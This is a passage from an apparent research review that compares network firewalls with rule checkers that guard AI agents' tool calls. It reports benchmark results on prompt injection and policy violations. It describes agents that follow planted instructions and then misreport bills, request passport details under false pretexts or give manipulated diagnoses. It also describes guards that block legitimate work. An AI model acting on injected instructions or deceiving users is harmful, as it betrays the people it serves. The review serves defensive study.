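The first four rows are accurate and support the comparison. Freed also explains how a firewall can work without information about anyone's goal. It is allowed to block any access that the site considers illegitimate, even if the traffic follows every technical standard. The site decides beforehand what is legitimate, and the firewall only applies that decision.

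Freed's second requirement, the transparency rule, is harder to meet. Under this rule, a firewall must not cause unintended failures of legitimate use. Administrators often broke it by blocking a whole family of control messages that they thought were risky, without knowing what one of them was for. That message notifies a sender that its packets are too big for part of the route. Without it, the sender keeps sending big packets and the connection stalls.

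False blocks also weaken security, because people find ways around them. Freed writes that some firewalls stay in use only because they have in effect been disabled. Agent guardrails could easily end up the same way. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, under a policy that let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The second drop reflects the strict policy more than the checker, since success did not fall in telecoms, where the legitimate tasks required no changes. Still, few operators would keep a policy that stops most legitimate work.

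The comparison is weakest in the last two rows of the table. A port number has a fixed range and a conventional meaning, while an argument in a tool call may be a paragraph of English, a database query or a program. It is hard to write a rule that distinguishes an apology from an admission of liability in the body of an email.

Yang tested how far better rules could close this gap. A hand-written set of rules for cloud systems raised accuracy on unseen cases from 48% to 56%. All of the gain came from threats with a recognisable fixed pattern. Where the danger depended on meaning, accuracy stayed at 29% for actions on data and databases and at 50% for attacks through software suppliers. Yang was promoting a rival approach and so had some stake in this result, but a second set of rules, tuned as far as possible to the test, also levelled off.

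Permitted tools can also have wide effects. When a firewall admits a request, the server behind it normally runs its own checks. Gont and Baker call each computer or application its own last line of defence, and they compare a firewall to skin, which keeps out common dirt but would not keep a body alive without an immune system. A tool may have no further defence behind it, particularly if the operator has given the agent a powerful account.

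The extreme case is a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. Permitting a shell permits almost anything, as permitting port 80 did when every application used it. Sistla and colleagues show that if an agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, a rule can forbid uploading a file that the agent copied from the server inventory. If the agent has only a shell, the checker receives only the text of each command, and a rule over that text can only approximate the same restriction. LeanGuard blocks tools whose effects it cannot model, and Sankar and colleagues report that calls to such tools made up 13% of those it stopped during attacks on DTap. Blocking these tools is the safe choice for a shop's refund agent, but a coding agent without a shell would be much less useful.

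A network program usually just fails when a firewall blocks it. When a guardrail blocks an agent, the agent makes a new plan, so the operator's rules have to withstand a series of different attempts.

### How well people write firewall rules

A rule checker, like a firewall, is only as good as its rules. Companies keep their firewall rules secret, so evidence about the quality of those rules is rare. Most of the evidence below comes from Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University, who also co-founded a company that sells software for analysing firewalls.

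Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets for Check Point's FireWall-1, collected in 2000 and 2001. He looked for 12 errors, such as letting any type of service into the network from outside, or letting administrators log in to the firewall over an unencrypted connection. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and almost 80% of the firewalls had both of the errors just described. Only one firewall had just a single error, and Wool judged that unsophisticated attackers could easily have penetrated all the others.

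He also measured the complexity of each set of rules:

complexity = rules + objects + interfaces × (interfaces − 1) / 2

Objects are the named computers and groups of computers that the rules refer to, and interfaces are the firewall's network connections. The last term counts the pairs of interfaces between which traffic can flow. The number of errors was roughly 1.5 plus the natural logarithm of complexity. A firewall of about average size, with 144 rules, 968 objects and 4 interfaces, has a complexity of 1,118 and a predicted count of between eight and nine of the 12 errors. Every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, though two others below 100 had at least six errors.

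Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX. He looked for 36 errors that either product could have. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule allowing some source to reach any destination using any service. About 42% let in Microsoft file-sharing traffic from outside, a route several internet worms had used.

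The two products store their rules differently, so he needed a new measure of complexity. For Check Point it was the number of rules multiplied by the number of interfaces, plus the number of objects. For Cisco it was the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for standard text. Errors again rose with complexity:

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A complexity of 1,000 therefore predicts 14 of the 36 errors, and 10,000 predicts 22.

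Neither sample was random. The firewalls belonged to organisations that were willing to pay for an audit, so messy ones may have been overrepresented. The link between complexity and errors may also be partly a result of how Wool counted them. Wool counted each type of error once per firewall, and a longer list of rules has more chances to contain at least one example of each type, even if it was written just as carefully. Longer lists may still be riskier, since an attacker may need only one bad rule.

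Wool did not know what the rules were for, or even which machines were web servers and which were desktops, so he counted only breaches of widely accepted guidelines. In the second study, for example, he counted an error if outside web traffic could reach more than 256 addresses, because few networks have that many web servers. He would not have counted a rule that exposed only one wrong machine. He therefore regarded his counts as a baseline and warned that the real protection might be worse. An auditor of an agent's rules would have the same difficulty, perhaps a greater one, because there are no long-established guidelines on who should get a refund.

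Newer firewall software helped only with default settings. In the first study, the average number of errors fell from 9.63 to 7.17 after Check Point changed its defaults. The second study covered only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, and the software version made no significant difference for either product. Vendors of rule checkers can likewise supply safe defaults, such as failing closed, but these will not correct a mistaken refund policy.

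Wool advised keeping rule sets small and buying a separate firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding rules to the main one. The equivalent for agents would be a short policy for each agent. LeanGuard's customer-service policies are short, but Sankar and colleagues had to describe and review the effects of 199 tools for DTap. A large company that puts all its agents behind one gateway could soon have a rule set as complicated as the ones Wool studied.

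### What people now call a firewall

Recent papers use the word "firewall" for very different things. *Faramesh* (2026) uses it for filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and contrasts these with systems that authorise each action. *ElephantBroker* (2026) calls its own system an "AI Firewall". Its main part is a hook that intercepts every tool call and can reject it before the tool runs, and a second part scans the text going to and from the model. *ControlNET* (2025) uses the word for a system that protects language models that look up documents before they answer.

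Several of these designs inspect meaning, which packet filters do not. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues at the company NeuralTrust proposed the Generative Application Firewall, which has five layers. The first three, which a network administrator would recognise, limit the rate of requests and block abusive addresses, check who may use which tool, and check the format of messages and tool calls. The fourth layer looks for malicious intent in a single message. The fifth follows the whole conversation, and Vendrell Farreny and colleagues expect that it will often need another language model.

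The reasoning follows the earlier history of firewalls. An attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules arrives as a correctly formatted web request from a normal address, so Vendrell Farreny and colleagues argue that defences must interpret its meaning. They suggest adding an eighth, "semantic" layer to the seven that engineers traditionally use to describe networks. They somewhat overstate the contrast when they write that web application firewalls judge every request in isolation, since in 2009 NIST described application firewalls that track sequences of commands. But they are right that those products were not built to interpret ordinary language.

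In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) compare the boundary of their proposed system to a firewall, but say that, unlike a conventional firewall, it concentrates on the meaning and content of incoming messages. They also want checks on sequences of actions, such as reading a database and then messaging an outsider. A rule checker with a journal can do this. They would ask a person about ambiguous cases with serious consequences.

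*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests TokenWall, a "semantic firewall" for personal agents that keep a memory between sessions. TokenWall intercepts text before it enters the agent's memory, reaches a tool or leaves the system. Fixed rules first block obvious violations. A small language model then checks the text along with its source, its destination and a short summary of what the owner wants, and a larger model handles difficult cases. TokenWall can allow the text, rewrite it, block it or ask the owner. The summary draws only on trusted signals and the owner's own requests, so that text in a planted email cannot be mistaken for the owner's instructions.

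In tests, 12.5% of 88 attacks succeeded against TokenWall, compared with 14.7% for the best competing defence. That is a difference of about two attacks, too few to establish that TokenWall is safer. Its advantage in convenience was clearer. It needed a person in 33.0% of the attack cases, compared with 69.3% for the competitor, and took 16.9 seconds per case instead of 64.3. It also let through 37 of 38 legitimate actions without asking anyone.

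TokenWall uses the owner's goal as evidence, whereas in the original comparison a checker could work without knowing it. TokenWall's models also have to read text that an attacker may have written, so it loses some of the protection that a checker has when it doesn't read such text.

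## How well does checking work when the checker knows nothing of the goal?

A rule checker can stop almost every action its rules forbid, even if it doesn't know what the user wants. Its effect on legitimate work varies far more. In some experiments agents completed more tasks with a checker than without one, and in others they could do hardly anything. This effect depends mostly on the rules themselves and on whether the checker can look up the facts needed to apply them.

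### A customer-service test with known answers

Most of the evidence comes from simulated customer-service tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). In each task, an agent working for a shop, an airline or a phone company receives a written policy, a set of tools and a request from a customer played by a second language model. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that read it and six that change it. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and a little over 100 in each of the other two domains.

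The score depends mainly on the final state of the database. As *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, an airline or retail run succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. The telecom tasks instead test conditions such as whether the customer's phone has service again. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the database should usually stay unchanged.

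Small differences in these scores mean little. Barres and colleagues report that the simulated retail customer in the benchmark's earlier version had a 40% error rate and a 12% critical error rate. The answer key also had mistakes, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the latest release includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks.

### Four checks for an airline's agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied how agents fail the airline tasks, using gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. In 78% of the model's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The airline's tools accept any well-formed call. For example, the cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the policy forbids cancelling that fare. The agent then tells the customer that the cancellation succeeded, and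 nothing in the transcript shows a problem.

They wrote four small checks in ordinary code, which they call gates:

- Block a cancellation unless the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and the flights already taken make it eligible.
- Block a baggage change that gets the free allowance wrong or removes bags against the policy.
- Block any change to the number of passengers.
- Block a change to a record that the agent has not yet read.

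Each gate reads the proposed call and the database, and returns a reason if it blocks the call. None of them uses the customer's goal.

With the gates, successes rose from 74 to 105 out of 250 runs (29.6% to 42.0%). Reddy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs, and the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

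Blocking an agent's actions helps it finish its work because a forbidden change usually ruins the task as well. If the agent cancels a ticket that it should have left alone, the database is wrong, and the run fails whatever the agent does next. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still explain the policy to the customer and succeed. Consistent with this explanation, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could easily be chance.

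A gate also works when the customer lies. In one task, the customer misdescribes the booking to get it cancelled. Agents without gates handled this correctly in at most one of 16 runs, while agents with gates did so in all 16, because the gate took the facts from the reservation, not the conversation.

The gates differed widely in precision. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the benchmark's own solution. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which were in the solution, so its precision was 100%. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were in the solution, so its precision was 5%. Both gates always give the same result for the same input, but that consistency did not make the baggage gate accurate.

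They also removed gates one at a time from a five-gate version of the set. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points. Removing any other gate, even the passenger gate, which had made no mistakes, raised it by 3 to 6 points. Changes of this size are weak evidence on 50 tasks, but they give no reason to think more gates are better. A correct block can also leave an agent stuck. In one task the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

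Two gaps in the experiment make it unclear how much the gates themselves helped. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they had in mind when writing them. They also did not try stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's prompt, which might have achieved part of the gain but would not have helped against the lying customer.

Gates add little where the tools already check calls. The benchmark's retail tools reject many forbidden calls with an error. On eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with gates, largely because a bug in one gate blocked retries that the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, which tests function calling, a gate blocked no calls in 200 tasks.

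The choice of tasks matters as much. On eight airline tasks with many forbidden changes, the same gates in the same runs gained 30.0 points instead of 12.4. FORGE, the reference monitor described earlier, raised success from 58% to 98%, but Yu and colleagues point out that this was on six selected tasks.

### Rules that the records can settle

Reddy and colleagues say that their method works only for "state-decidable" policies, those where a fixed test on the call and the system's current state can determine whether the policy allows the call. With a journal of earlier calls, the same idea extends to rules that depend on those calls. More generally, a rule is decidable from the visible facts if situations with the same visible facts always have the same right answer under that rule.

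The rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" can be checked against the database, which records the cabin class. A ban on changing the number of passengers can be checked the same way. But under the airline's policy, insurance covers cancellation only for certain reasons, and the database may show that a customer bought insurance without showing whether the customer is ill or has changed plans. Yu and colleagues left this clause out of the rules they used for scoring. A model that read the whole policy applied the clause and flagged changes that those rules had passed.

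Many ordinary rules depend on the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy are procedural. For example, the agent must offer insurance and get an answer, or show a summary and get an explicit yes before it books. A checker that receives only the call and its arguments cannot test such rules.

An operator can often make a rule decidable by recording more information. LeanGuard reads consent from a confirmation screen, and the checker that Yu and colleagues built looks for it in the customer's messages. Both can work without information about why the customer wants the booking, but they need a definition of valid consent, and that definition omits part of what the policy requires. The policy says that the agent must list the details before the customer agrees, but Yu and colleagues left that requirement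 out of their scoring rules because they had no mechanical test for it.

A small experiment suggests that collecting the facts is harder than judging them. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same structured facts to a logic program, hand-written scoring code and a language model. All three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. However, the facts included a profile of what each task permitted, so the experiment did not test checking without knowledge of the goal.

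### Counting violations instead of successes

A run can break the policy and still pass. For example, if an agent changes an address without asking but the customer wanted the change, the final database is correct. Yu and colleagues therefore counted violations directly when they tested NOMOS, their system that uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules. The agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. NOMOS enforced ten rules for the airline and five for the shop. To avoid scoring NOMOS by its own rules, they scored the runs with separate hand-written sets of 16 and 11 rules.

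| | Airline, no checker | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no checker | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Of these, calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Runs that passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The most common violation was making a change without the customer's confirmation. Yu and colleagues read the policy as requiring a separate confirmation for each change. If one confirmation can cover a group of changes that the agent announced together, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. The checker still helps a lot on this reading, but the retail gain in the last row of the table almost disappears.

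Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 got through because NOMOS had no rule for the two clauses they broke, one on where a refund may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself.

NOMOS also blocked some legitimate requests. The policy lets a customer with a basic economy ticket move to a better cabin on the same flights, but the same tool handles cabin changes and flight changes, and NOMOS blocked both. The hand-written scoring rules contain the same mistake, so the table counts a few permitted upgrades as violations. Excluding these would lower the airline's starting rate only to 63.5%.

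The rise in airline success is weak evidence that a guarded agent still does the work it should. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as calling for a refusal, so an agent that never changed anything could score up to 48%, provided it told customers what they needed to know. The agent with NOMOS scored 47.6%. Yu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, whose success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. It made only 28 changes in all those runs, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. Refusing was the correct answer in such cases, which counts in the checker's favor.

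The retail tasks are better evidence on that point. The agent made nearly as many changes with NOMOS as without it, but violations fell by almost four fifths. Task success dropped slightly, which could be due to chance.

### What a model judge still found

LeanGuard has the strictest guarantee of the systems tested here. Sankar and colleagues ran the tests of five Qwen models described earlier on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, while agents with LeanGuard executed none. This follows from the design, because the same rules determine which calls can run and which count as violations. The experiment is more informative about the rules' drawbacks and what they leave out.

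Overall task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard's refusals included explanations, and to 68.9% when they did not. The first drop could be chance, but the second probably is not. With explanations, success rose by about 2.5 points in both the airline and telecom tasks but fell in retail from 73.9% to 66.0%. Retail success also fell by 11.9 points in four further runs of one model on a smaller set of tasks, so the retail loss is probably real. Part of it may be due to one retail rule that was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls.

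The largest model also judged each run against the full written policy, which includes requirements outside the formal rules. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs, 5.6% of runs with bare refusals and 6.5% of runs with explained refusals. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

Of the 97 calls that the judge flagged in those runs, 60 fell under rules that LeanGuard enforces, so the 6.5% is not the share of runs in which the rules had a gap. In 38 of the 60, LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation, but the judge read the conversation and did not think the customer had agreed. Some of those confirmations were wrong. In the other 22, the judge lacked facts that LeanGuard had looked up, such as whether a customer who wanted roaming was abroad.

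Another 34 calls fell under no rule. Some breached the written policy, for example by handing the customer to a human agent too soon. Others concerned the order in which the agent dealt with a customer's requests, which the policy does not regulate. The remaining three only read data. The gap is clearly not zero, but its true size is unknown because the judge may also have missed violations.

### Attacks and a read-only policy

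The customers in τ²-bench are mostly honest. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more hostile test, with simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Of its 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks. In a direct attack the user asks for something harmful, and in an indirect one an outsider plants instructions in a tool, a document or a message. The test then checks the simulated service to see, for example, whether a payment went through.

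The attacks also work on well-known products. Chen and colleagues tested several agents built on strong models of the time, such as GPT-5.5. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded against even the most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code.

Sankar and colleagues ran their five models on seven of DTap's 14 domains. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Both rates fell mainly because LeanGuard's policy for DTap requires an explicit grant for every effect of a call, and the experiment issued grants only for reading. An agent could look up a flight but could not book one, regardless of who had asked for the booking or why.

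| Domain | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without and with LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1%, 75.3% | 55.1%, 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1%, 29.0% | 72.4%, 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6%, 0.0% | 64.3%, 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7%, 0.0% | 35.6%, 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9%, 0.3% | 53.8%, 14.2% |

Legitimate tasks in telecom rarely needed changes. Those in travel and finance did, and the agents completed none of them. The medical result is weak evidence about checking in general, because LeanGuard blocked the agent from registering patients and most tasks ended at that step. Across the other domains, the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5%.

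Sankar and colleagues traced 1,918 legitimate cases that an agent completed only without LeanGuard. In 992 of them, the first action LeanGuard blocked was registering a patient, and in 810 it was some other unauthorised change. LeanGuard blocked nothing in only 13 cases.

The travel and finance figures do not show that a checker can separate good bookings from bad ones. A travel company would have to authorise bookings, and some attacks would then succeed. Sankar and colleagues accept that a policy allowing legitimate changes would protect less well, but they did not measure how much less. The percentages are also rough because many runs, particularly medical ones, ended without a verdict and were not counted.

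Even with every change forbidden, 289 direct and indirect attacks succeeded. LeanGuard let through no call that changed anything in these attacks, and in 158 of them the agent made no permitted call. The harm was in what the agent told the user, which a checker on tool calls does not examine. The agent misreported a bill, asked for passport details under a false pretext or gave a manipulated diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks that DTap scores only by the agent's reply, the success rate fell just from 41.0% to 30.2%.

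### Stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments were small or old. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B date from 2024, and the largest Qwen model has 27 billion parameters. A better model should break fewer rules without a checker, so the checker would have less to prevent, but each false block would still do as much damage.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Reddy and colleagues tested their four airline gates on OpenAI's gpt-5.2, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They did not repeat this experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, so the model was still attempting calls that broke the gates' rules. But in three tasks where gates blocked calls, the model did worse with the gates than without them.

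Kang and colleagues tested a broader rule checker called ToolGuard, which uses code generated from the airline policy to check a call's arguments. They counted a task as a success only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. ToolGuard raised GPT 5.4's success rate from 46% to 52%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58%.

Claude's results show how a checker can hurt a good agent. On the 24 tasks that called for a refusal, Claude already scored 95.8%, and ToolGuard raised this to 100%. On the 26 tasks that called for a change, Claude's score fell from 50.0% to 19.2% because ToolGuard blocked legitimate changes.

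Kang and colleagues propose instead a model judge that reads the whole conversation before each change. With it, the three models scored 58%, 78% and 60%. Some of these gains could be chance, since there were only 50 tasks, and the judge is their own product. But they also ran a control in which they hid the conversation from a simpler version of the judge, and the agent failed all 104 runs that called for a change. The judge's advantage therefore came from seeing the conversation and not just from being a language model.

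A rule checker with better records might therefore do better. Yu and colleagues built a similar judge and compared it with NOMOS, which does record whether the customer has agreed. They found no significant difference in task success, but runs with the judge took 74% longer. But their agent was the small Gemma model, so the comparison may not hold for Claude.

Rules did better in a test with fewer conversations and more confidential data. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) put a checker between agents running on four models and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and technical problems. The checker blocks forbidden calls and removes protected records and fields from a tool's reply before the agent reads it.

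A run failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Such failures fell from 57.6% of runs to 0.2%. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. But Millstone and colleagues estimate that the share of runs with useful, permitted work and no leak rose by 21.8 points, so many of the lost successes had involved a leak or a forbidden change. They work for Redpanda, which has its own production version of the system. They also report that the system failed in four runs where the agent worked out an exact protected value it had never received, and in another where it learned something from the number of records left after filtering.

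Persistent customers are harder to handle. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, simulated shoppers who each want something the shop's policy explicitly forbids. The shoppers invent a story, claim authority or urgency, and change tactics when the agent refuses. Across six models, two runtime defences reduced the failure rate by only 8.35% and 9.41% on average.

The scoring explains part of this poor result. In many tasks, the shopper fails to get a forbidden action and then asks for something the policy allows. If the agent refuses that too, the run counts as a failure. In one scenario, the shopper wants a refund issued as a new gift card and sent to an outside email address. A checker can block the new card, but it cannot make the agent carry out a permitted request afterwards.

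## Can a rule checker tell what an action is for?

A rule checker cannot tell what an action is for if the action and its visible facts fit more than one purpose. It can sometimes rule out a purpose, but only if someone specifies that purpose and describes how a person pursuing it would act. Privacy researchers worked out much of this between 2011 and 2015, because privacy laws often limit what organisations may use personal data for.

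### Same facts, same verdict

A checker's decision rule turns the visible facts of a situation into a verdict. If the refund and the theft have the same visible facts, any rule, however clever, gives them the same verdict, so the checker must either allow the theft or block the refund. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) makes the same point about hospital audits. A physician may do exactly the same thing for different purposes, so an auditor who sees only the physician's behaviour can never be sure of the purpose.

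The argument is valid, but how much it matters depends on how common each case is and how much harm each error does. As an invented example, suppose an assistant proposes 100 payments with identical visible facts, of which 95 are refunds the user asked for and 5 are thefts. A rule that allows them all makes 5 errors, and a rule that blocks them all makes 95. But a theft is usually worse than a blocked refund. If a theft does harm *L* and a false block does harm *c*, allowing everything does 5*L* of harm and blocking everything does 95*c*, so blocking does less harm once a theft is more than 19 times as harmful as a false block. Blocking a random half of the payments would on average let through 2.5 thefts and stop 47.5 refunds. The resulting harm is exactly halfway between the two extremes, so random blocking is never better than the better of the two rules.

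Suppose the checker can also look up whether the recipient has recently paid the user, and it finds a recent payment for 93 refunds and one theft. It finds none for the other two refunds because those people asked for their money in a new account. It finds one for the theft because the attacker sent a small payment first.

| Rule | Thefts allowed | Refunds blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
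| Allow every payment | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Block every payment | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Allow only if the recipient has paid the user | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The new rule has the lowest total cost of the three when a theft costs between half and 93 times as much as a false block, a range that covers most realistic cases. But the checker still does not determine what any payment is for. The 94 payments it allows, 93 refunds and one theft, have identical visible facts, so the original argument still applies to them.

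An extra fact can matter more than the ability to interpret conversation. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, the model judge flagged 18 roaming activations without knowing that the line was abroad.

The extra fact can also be the user's goal. *MetaPermit* (2026) works through a case much like the two send_money payments. Its policy allows a refund when the account and amount match what the user wanted, and blocks an attacker's transfer through the same tool because the recipient does not match. The policy applies a fixed, ordered list of rules exactly, but it relies on a language model's estimate of whether the arguments fit the goal.

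### Purpose as part of a plan

We can't tell whether a checker has identified an action's purpose without a definition of purpose. Tschantz and colleagues wanted one for rules like those in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which lets hospital staff use a patient's record for treatment or billing but not for gossip. Earlier systems for enforcing such rules assumed that someone had already labelled each action with its purpose.

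They define an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. Formally, the action must belong to an optimal plan for the purpose, and the plan must contain no redundant steps.

An action can be for a purpose without succeeding or being necessary, so a rule for identifying purpose should require neither. A physician who orders a test to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for diagnosis even if the test fails. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, sending the record to one of them in particular is not necessary, but it is still for diagnosis. Non-redundancy is a weaker condition than necessity. An action is non-redundant if removing it from the sequence, with everything else unchanged, would leave the purpose less well served.

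The definition fits ordinary usage fairly well. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, reports a survey with 187 analysed responses about a hospital whose policy allows it to share records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient, 95% said the worker had obeyed the policy even though the treatment failed. When the worker's only goal was to cut costs, 71% said the worker had broken the policy even though the treatment succeeded. The questions mentioned plans, which may have led people to think in those terms. They also stated what the worker was planning, which no access log records.

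The formal version uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone making a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model lists the possible states of the world and the actions available. For each action in each state, it gives the probability of every next state and a reward, which here measures how well the action serves the purpose. A plan *σ* names one action for every state. The value of following *σ* from state *s* is:

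V(*σ*, *s*) = r(*s*, *σ*(*s*)) + γ × Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *σ*(*s*)) × V(*σ*, *s*′)

The sum runs over every possible next state *s*′. The value is the reward for the current action plus the average value of the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a higher value from any state.

### The physician and the X-ray

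Tschantz and colleagues apply this to a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays by a new method. He takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to his practice. He is allowed to send it only for treatment, but an auditor suspects that he wants the fee.

In the model, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise he has to send it to the practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 and every other step is worth 0. The paper leaves γ open, so take γ = 0.9. The values are then:

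- **Clear X-ray, diagnose at once:** 12
- **Clear X-ray, send it first and then diagnose:** 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8
- **Unclear X-ray, send it:** 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 0) = 8.64
- **Unclear X-ray, stop:** 0

A physician who cares only about treatment would therefore diagnose from clear X-rays and send the unclear ones. At the start, this plan is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8.64), or about 10.5, while sending every X-ray is worth about 9.5.

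The formula alone would also accept a plan that sends the record again after the diagnosis, since by then there is no reward left to delay. The definition therefore needs the separate condition on redundancy, which discards a plan if another optimal plan takes the same steps and stops sooner.

Suppose the log shows that the physician sent the X-ray even though it was clear. No optimal plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray, so on this model he broke the rule. If the X-ray was unclear, treatment required sending it. But suppose he also makes a profit of 9 each time he sends an X-ray. A physician who cared only about profit would have sent this one too, and the two physicians' logs would be identical up to that point.

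By Tschantz and colleagues' own numbers, the honest physician's whole plan is not optimal for profit, though they write that it is. A physician who cared only about money would send the clear X-rays as well, because each one earns 9 and a diagnosis earns nothing. Over many patients, the honest physician would send about one X-ray in ten and the greedy one would send them all, so an auditor with a long record could tell them apart. But the auditor still could not detect a greedy physician who deliberately sent only the unclear X-rays.

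This assumes that the log records whether the X-ray was clear. If it records only that he took an X-ray, sent it and made a diagnosis, the auditor has to consider both the case where the X-ray was clear and the case where it wasn't, and can't prove a violation in either.

### "Only for" and "not for"

Privacy policies contain two kinds of purpose rule. HIPAA lets staff use records *only for* listed purposes. Yahoo's email policy, as Tschantz and colleagues quoted it, said the company did *not* use the content of messages *for* marketing. An auditor tests both kinds by asking whether any optimal, non-redundant plan for the named purpose could have produced the recorded actions.

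| Rule | No such plan fits the record | Some such plan fits the record |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violation | Undecided |
| Not for profit | Compliance | Undecided |

The right-hand column is "undecided" for both rules because another purpose may fit the record just as well. An observer can sometimes prove that an action was not for a given purpose, but can never prove from behaviour that it was. An auditor may therefore catch a violation of an "only for" rule but cannot certify compliance with it.

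Tschantz and colleagues don't think this matters much, because someone whose record fits the permitted purpose is still doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. The patient with the unclear X-ray gets the test he needs either way. They also advise auditors of "not for" rules to investigate only records that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one, since a physician with an innocent explanation will give it.

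The same reasoning would catch the theft in the send_money example, but only if the observer knows the task. Paying somebody is part of an optimal plan for refunding them but not of any sensible plan for summarising an inbox, so an observer who knows the task is "summarise the inbox" can prove that the payment was not for it. A checker with fixed rules has no task to compare the payment with, and task-derived rules are an attempt to supply one.

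### What the method needs

An auditor using this method needs a model of the environment's states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and such models grow quickly. Tschantz and colleagues tested one in which a physician decides whose records to read. When the physician could remember two past actions, the model had 1,088 states and one audit took up to 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three, it had 16,250 states and an audit took up to 70 minutes. By their formula, four would give 287,712 states. Computers have improved since then, but someone still has to work out the probabilities and rewards, and an office assistant can take far more actions than the physician in this model.

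The method also assumes that the actor is rational and always picks an optimal plan. Tschantz and colleagues accept that people do not. An honest physician who plans badly therefore looks like a violator, and a physician who pursues profit incompetently may be cleared. The same problem would arise with an AI agent that reads the same order twice. The second reading is redundant, so a strict auditor would conclude that it was not for the customer's request.

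Checking is harder still when a person has several purposes, but the method can work if the person considers them one after another. Suppose Yahoo renames its games site for marketing reasons and then tells its users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues count the message as customer service, because marketing played no part in the later decision to send it. So the message doesn't break a promise not to contact children for marketing.

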